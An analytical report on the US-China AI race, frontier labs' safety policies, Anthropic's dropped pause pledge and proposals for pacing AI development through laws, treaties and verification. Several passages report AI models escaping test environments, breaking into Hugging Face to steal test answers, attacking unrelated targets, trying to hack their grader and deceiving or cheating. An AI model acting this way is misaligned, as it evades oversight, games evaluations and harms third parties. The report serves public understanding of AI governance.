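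In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), the paper behind the Transformer article, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu and two colleagues trace how technology companies used the story of a race with China to obtain export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They draw on advertisements, testimony, lobbying and the careers of officials. They make a strong case that the story spread through people who could gain from it, though they accept that some of those people sincerely believed it. A history like this can show who made an argument and what happened next, but not what the government would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

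### What the public thinks

An experiment could help to settle this. Researchers would tell some people that the United States is racing China, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' support for safety rules. Nobody seems to have published a good version.

The closest attempt dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The survey did not ask about rules for American developers, and it came four years before ChatGPT.

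*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much more recent but tests something else. Its researchers asked people in seven countries, on a seven-point scale, whether AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive, and political ideology made no difference. The researchers then showed people packages of rules with randomly varied features to find out which ones they preferred, but the race was not one of those features.

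Polls suggest that Americans want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's think tank, in spring 2025, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. About as many said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The poll did not ask people to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, and that question might get a different answer. Public opinion of AI has worsened since then. In September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, Garekar reported that members of Congress were under growing pressure to act but had no firm plans.

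### China's rules

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep to "core socialist values". A stricter first draft required a licence before launch in every case and required output to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, called it "far less onerous".

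The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees this leniency as a strategy to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If she is right, Beijing's reasoning is similar to the argument heard in Washington. But outsiders know little about how Beijing reached the decision, and complaints from companies that could not comply might also explain it. Beijing kept the controls on political content, which it cares about most.

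The two governments can also agree on light rules. In 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed non-binding, American-backed principles that favour regulating AI sector by sector and advise against new regulatory agencies.

China has since moved towards more regulation. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. China's State Council had already put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, so the announcement does not mean that a law is close. If China passes one, it will weaken the claim that American rules would only give an advantage to a rival without rules.

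### Whether rules have slowed either country

Safety rules have slowed American developers very little so far. The clearest delay was the two-week ban on Anthropic's models, which would use up at most about 15% of a three-month lead over China. A full 30-day review would take about twice as long, but companies can decline it.

Removing rules has not visibly widened the American lead either. On the index that Raschka used, the lag of the leading Chinese open-weight model roughly halved between January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and November 2026. Chinese labs narrowed the gap under mandatory registration and security assessments, while American developers had few federal rules to follow. Many other things changed in those 22 months, so the figures do not show that deregulation hurt American companies. China's rules also mostly control the content models produce for the public,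 so they offer little evidence of how far months of testing for dangerous abilities would set a lab back.

Chip controls have probably slowed AI more than any other government rules. On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan said the controls limit Chinese labs' compute and make it harder for them to train models at the American scale. Edelman described very long waits to connect new power supplies to the grid in the United States, and said that far more data centres had been announced there than were on their way to completion, partly because of permits. A government mainly concerned with speed would gain more by shortening those waits than by dropping safety tests that companies mostly do not have to take.

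Neither the United States nor China has yet required developers to prove, before releasing a frontier model, that people can keep it under control. People who use the race to argue against regulation oppose this rule more than any other, and nobody has measured what it would cost.

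## How competition has changed AI companies' safety commitments

Because there are so few binding rules, companies set most of the limits on frontier models themselves. Twelve companies had published such a policy by early 2026, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of them is Chinese. Companies can rewrite their own policies, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

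### How the policies work

Each policy pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. A threshold is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The company tests its models for that ability and is supposed to apply the matching safeguards once a model has it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for it include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and precautions against theft of the model's weights.

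OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a model that reached Critical, and that only the cybersecurity thresholds triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest update an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

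### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) has since confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

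The conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds by itself, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when it matters most, after a rival has released a dangerous model, because a second model with similar abilities may then add little to the danger.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols in its own safety framework "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of comparable models uses them. The company has revised the framework twice since then.

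### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety commitments used to be stronger. PC Gamer quotes its original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In a footnote, however, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

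On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is greatest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal it, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, records of all its critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee that these will be enough. In February it set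 the threshold for such AI at the ability to double the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate uses a different baseline, but the threshold is clearly no longer remote.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself against. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

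#### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the February policy covers three situations involving competitors.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them, and delay if necessary.
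- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but it has added a procedural check. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 allows the company to defend a risky model partly by arguing that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, must approve it.

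#### The stated reason

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

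The argument is sound for a long pause, which could remove Anthropic from the frontier, but much weaker for a short one. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for a few weeks or months and dropped only the open-ended part. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place, which any company can believe about itself.

#### The critics

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

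The largest protest came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February change. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

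It is fair to say that Anthropic "weakened" its promise, at least the one to pause, but it did not do so "quietly", since it announced the new policy and published its reasons. The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to develop faster.

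#### The company's defence

In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Critics wanted a promise because the company could also choose not to pause.

Dario Amodei's better defence is Anthropic's conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also announces that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies tend to be within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is almost half of a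 three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused anyway. The delay counts in its favour, though it came less than two weeks after the statement and the company chose the timing.

### Which rivals the companies mean

| Statement | What it is meant to justify | Rivals named |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Possibly not adopting its own protocols | Other organisations in the field |
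| OpenAI, April 2025 | Possibly relaxing its safeguards | Any other frontier developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropping the unilateral promise to pause | Other AI developers |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Refusing to stop AI development altogether | "Authoritarian states" |

None of the company clauses singles out China. Amodei cites China as a reason not to stop, and a long halt could let Chinese labs catch up. But in a delay of weeks, American competitors matter most because they are the closest. The February change is therefore better evidence of a race between companies than between countries.

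### Signs of haste

If competition is making companies careless, we would expect them to spend less time testing their models. In 2025 The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. By then OpenAI was relying more on automated tests, which are faster than human ones, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. But some faults appear only after long use, however quickly the tests run.

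Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That was a reasonable change when models were improving more slowly. At twice the pace, models change as much in six months as they used to in a year, and the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports also covers twice as much change as it would have before. However, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

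Releases also follow one another quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview appeared 61 days after that. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, and faster research would shorten the gaps even if every test took as long as before.

Staff accounts are more worrying. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new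 safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Public events support the anonymous sources' accounts, though such sources can exaggerate. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that one former employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety and spoke at a protest outside its offices.

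Other evidence points towards more caution. Amodei says Anthropic recently held back new frontier models from general release because its classifiers were not good enough, and limited internal use of another model. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of competition. If AI now speeds up AI research, models could advance faster than safety work even at a company without rivals, though that company could wait for the safety work to catch up.

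### Whether competition can reward safety

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, in what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few have done so, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect, and other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

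Safety policies did spread this way. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges the influence of responsible scaling policies, an idea it credits to METR. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and the White House Accord calls for outside checks at six companies.

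Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but rumours were also circulating that the company had found ways to defeat encryption, so the delay may not explain the rise.

The same policies also provide evidence against Amodei's view. Companies copied the practice of publishing thresholds, but by the spring of 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all left themselves room to do less if their rivals did. A year later Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, moving towards its competitors on the most demanding commitment. This fits the formal models' prediction that competition weakens time-consuming precautions before those that customers and recruits like.

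Amodei accepts part of this criticism. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on how fast its rivals would have moved without it, which nobody can observe.

### Slowing down alone

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thinks a company worried about AI can slow down without anyone's permission. In September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his advice that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and said that product liability,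 which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already gives them a reason to be careful.

Sacks was right that a company can act alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested early in the year that no single company could slow down without regulation. In November, Anthropic slowed down without it. Sacks's advice works less well for a long delay, because a company that stops removes only its own share of the danger, and a competitor a few months behind can take its customers and its place at the frontier. Liability is also a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

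Anthropic's plans give a rough idea of how much less a company will do without a law that also binds its competitors. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

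## Whether the two countries could slow down together

A waiting period in American law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. People who want AI to develop more slowly have therefore looked for an arrangement that covers both countries, and in 2026 the heads of several American AI companies publicly asked for one. By early December the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits.

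### The July statement

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The signatories were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

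The statement said the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside body to confirm that everyone was doing so. He said they did not want a pause.

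A security breach at OpenAI had alarmed many of them. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

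### Amodei's change of mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and if every democracy slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could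 take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also answers an objection to earlier calls for a pause, that it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and Amodei compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study this behaviour directly.

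The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
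3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Amodei's position on China has changed less since January than it seems. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard points to what he calls the essay's "China clause", under which democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The January essay similarly proposed denying chips to authoritarian countries and using the time gained to build AI more carefully.

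The clause limits how much time Amodei's plan can gain. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but has also estimated that the American lead is seldom more than six to twelve months. Coordination among democracies could therefore provide at most the low end of that range, unless chip controls widened the lead. A longer delay would depend on China slowing down too.

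Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself, warning in his writing on safety that advanced AI may escape human control but assuming in his writing on China that it will obey whichever state owns it. This criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. It is stronger against the fear of Chinese military domination, which requires Beijing to keep control of its systems.

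### Support from rivals

Pressure had been building before the essay appeared. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views within about a week. Around the same time, Pachocki said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

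Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call on the day it appeared and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed. Amodei asked the government for a waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman put more emphasis on diplomacy, and had told Fortune the day before that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety.

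### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump answered on 13 September from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States led China, he wanted to keep it that way, and whoever won with AI would win. He said "we can put guardrails", but accused "negative forces" of raising things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, adds that Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress.

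The Chinese government was no more receptive. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. The commerce ministry treated the essay as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply and openly trying to widen the American lead.

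Either government could reject this essay and still support safety talks. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models. But he thought an agreement was still a long way off, because the two countries had not settled basic matters such as the role of government and which models to test. American advocates of a deal also have to answer Xiang's objection, since a government will not willingly sign an agreement that its rival presents as a way to stay ahead.

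### What the two governments put in writing

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of results that nearly match on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House used almost the same words, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but wrote "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's list does not mention such an agreement.

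Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but put less in writing than before. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would be the most important result of the meeting, but Voice of America found it in no written statement. *Trump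 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | In writing | In writing |
| Calling AI "super intelligence", September | In writing | Not on the published list |
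| Some "joint guardrails", November | Trump's remarks, without details | Says only that AI should stay under human control |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | In no written statement |

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but firmer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts.

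Rivalry continued alongside the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls.

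### What a slowdown would limit

"Pacing" is easy to support partly because it is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how to enforce it, so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits no known mechanism would bring. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, after more incidents or more evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and worries that they will adopt a badly designed version.

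The most detailed design for two rival countries is a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, rather than just slow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to carry out the halt. People could go on using existing AI.

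The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, so nobody could legally train a model like it again. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check.

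Another plan, from Amodei, would restrict automated research by writing a wait of 60 to 90 days into American law. Anthropic's releases were 61 to 73 days apart last winter, so a 75-day wait would usually have left its researchers working with the model before the newest one. They would still have benefited from AI assistance, but about one generation late. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself could grow over time.

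Parrack, writing for Forethought, proposes capping the compute that American labs use for research without limiting how much AI they sell. This plan does not need China's consent. The United States could cap its research compute at, for example, twice China's and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

| Plan | What it limits | Who has to agree | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
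| Amodei's outline for a law | Use of new models to build the next ones | Congress | Partly spent, with chip controls to protect it |
| Parrack's cap | Compute spent on research | American labs or Congress | Kept or increased |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training runs, large groups of chips and some research | The United States, China and eventually most countries | Given up in models |
| September 2026 agreement | Nothing | Already agreed | Unaffected |

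Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. The two governments could therefore begin a pause on their own, but they would need other countries to join for it to last for decades.

### How to check

Training frontier AI models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by tracing supply chains and electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and inspecting at short notice. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

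A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Huawei's Horinger site, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about seven hours. Small hidden groups of chips are therefore nearly useless for a banned training run, but at a large site inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

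At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later detect whether they are training a new model or running an existing one, so that fewer inspections are needed. Both methods could reveal sensitive information.

Amodei's embedded evaluators look at a company's practices as well as its hardware. Banks already accept government supervisors on similar terms. The arrangement can reassure Washington and other American companies that Anthropic is keeping its promises. It would reassure Beijing much less, because METR, one of the evaluators, is American. DeepSeek is also unlikely to let METR in. Each country would want inspectors it trusts at the other's sites.

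Arms control offers a good and a bad precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a missile factory in each other's country. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no such inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Large data centres could be inspected much as missile factories were, but research on better algorithms would be harder to inspect because, like biological research, it can be done by a small team in an ordinary building.

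### If one side cheats

If one side broke the agreement, the other's simplest response would be to speed up again. Governments could also impose sanctions, withhold chips or, as in the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, attack the offending project. Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions to bring reluctant countries into the agreement, and they expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to suppress dangerous projects outside it.

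These threats work only if the cheating country is caught before it has gained much, so it matters how much hidden work can achieve. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Suppose both countries cut their research compute to a quarter, which halves their speed, and one secretly uses another tenth of its original compute. Its speed rises from 50% to about 59% of normal, so a year of cheating gains it about one month of normal progress.

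If both countries stopped research completely, the same hidden tenth of its compute would let a cheating country work at about 32% of its normal speed and gain almost four months in a year. Under these assumptions, the same violation gains more than three times as much under a complete halt as under a half-speed limit, so a halt needs much better verification. The relationship between compute and speed is only approximate, and the gain would be larger if the hidden project could use AI to speed up its own development.

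The risk that checks would miss cheating is therefore a stronger argument against a long, total halt than against a moderate slowdown. If a country slowed down moderately and found out after a year that the other had cheated, it would have lost far less ground than the American lead over China, by any of the usual measures.

### Better algorithms

Any limit on training compute weakens with time, because developers learn to get more from each calculation. Aschenbrenner estimated that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now could match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. A run just below 10²² FLOP would need no inspection under the treaty's current thresholds, and 16 chips could finish it in about two weeks.

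The treaty would have to lower its thresholds or slow algorithmic research, and Scher and colleagues plan for both. Halving the rate of improvement would extend the four years to more than eight. But a ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips, and it would criminalise some work that scientists now publish freely. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI, or in ways of developing it, could make their proposal less effective.

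The proposed training limit was meant to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, but current models already do part of that research. Under an agreement that lets people keep running existing models, a lab could have thousands of permitted AI agents look for better algorithms. No training run would break the limit until someone used those algorithms. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the work of running models as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive. Amodei's waiting period addresses this problem more directly than a training limit does, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm that no researcher had used a new model during the wait.

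### Who would stay in second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal that slows both countries.

This treats export controls as something to trade, whereas Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries cooperate on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip restrictions. Such laws would slow China, but they could leave an American president with less to offer in a negotiation, because only Congress could repeal them.

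The threat is also weaker for some chips than for others. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry, so refusing to sell them would do China little harm for now. Access to rented chips abroad matters more to Chinese labs, and Washington restricted that access in November without asking for a slowdown in return.

Limiting both countries to the same level of model would still favour the United States, which could run about nine times as many copies. Scher and colleagues suggest making such a limit more acceptable by offering countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If chips could reliably be prevented from training new models but still run existing ones, the United States could sell China more of them at less risk. American officials would still worry about the military uses of those models, and China would have to trust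 hardware that the United States had designed to restrict it.

Americans have the opposite complaint, that a treaty would give away a lead they have invested in. Parrack replies that theft could wipe out that lead anyway, because American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Slowing down, he adds, would give them time to improve their security.

### Antitrust law

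American companies face a legal obstacle to agreeing among themselves to slow down, even before any agreement with China. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks very much like one. Good intentions are a poor defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to avoid competing on price to protect public safety.

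On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. The companies face greater legal risk if they privately agree on a date or a limit.

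Companies have several ways to slow down despite antitrust law. Each can do so on its own, as Anthropic has. Congress can set the same waiting period for everyone, which would leave no private agreement to punish. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would object to a specific agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed this kind of guidance. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a deal among companies but hardly any obstacle to a law or treaty, which would need political support instead.

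### Whether the companies are helping themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning it should design the rules. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Boris Babic, of the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead. Critics could also point to METR's finding in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this finding alongside Amodei's appeals for a slowdown.

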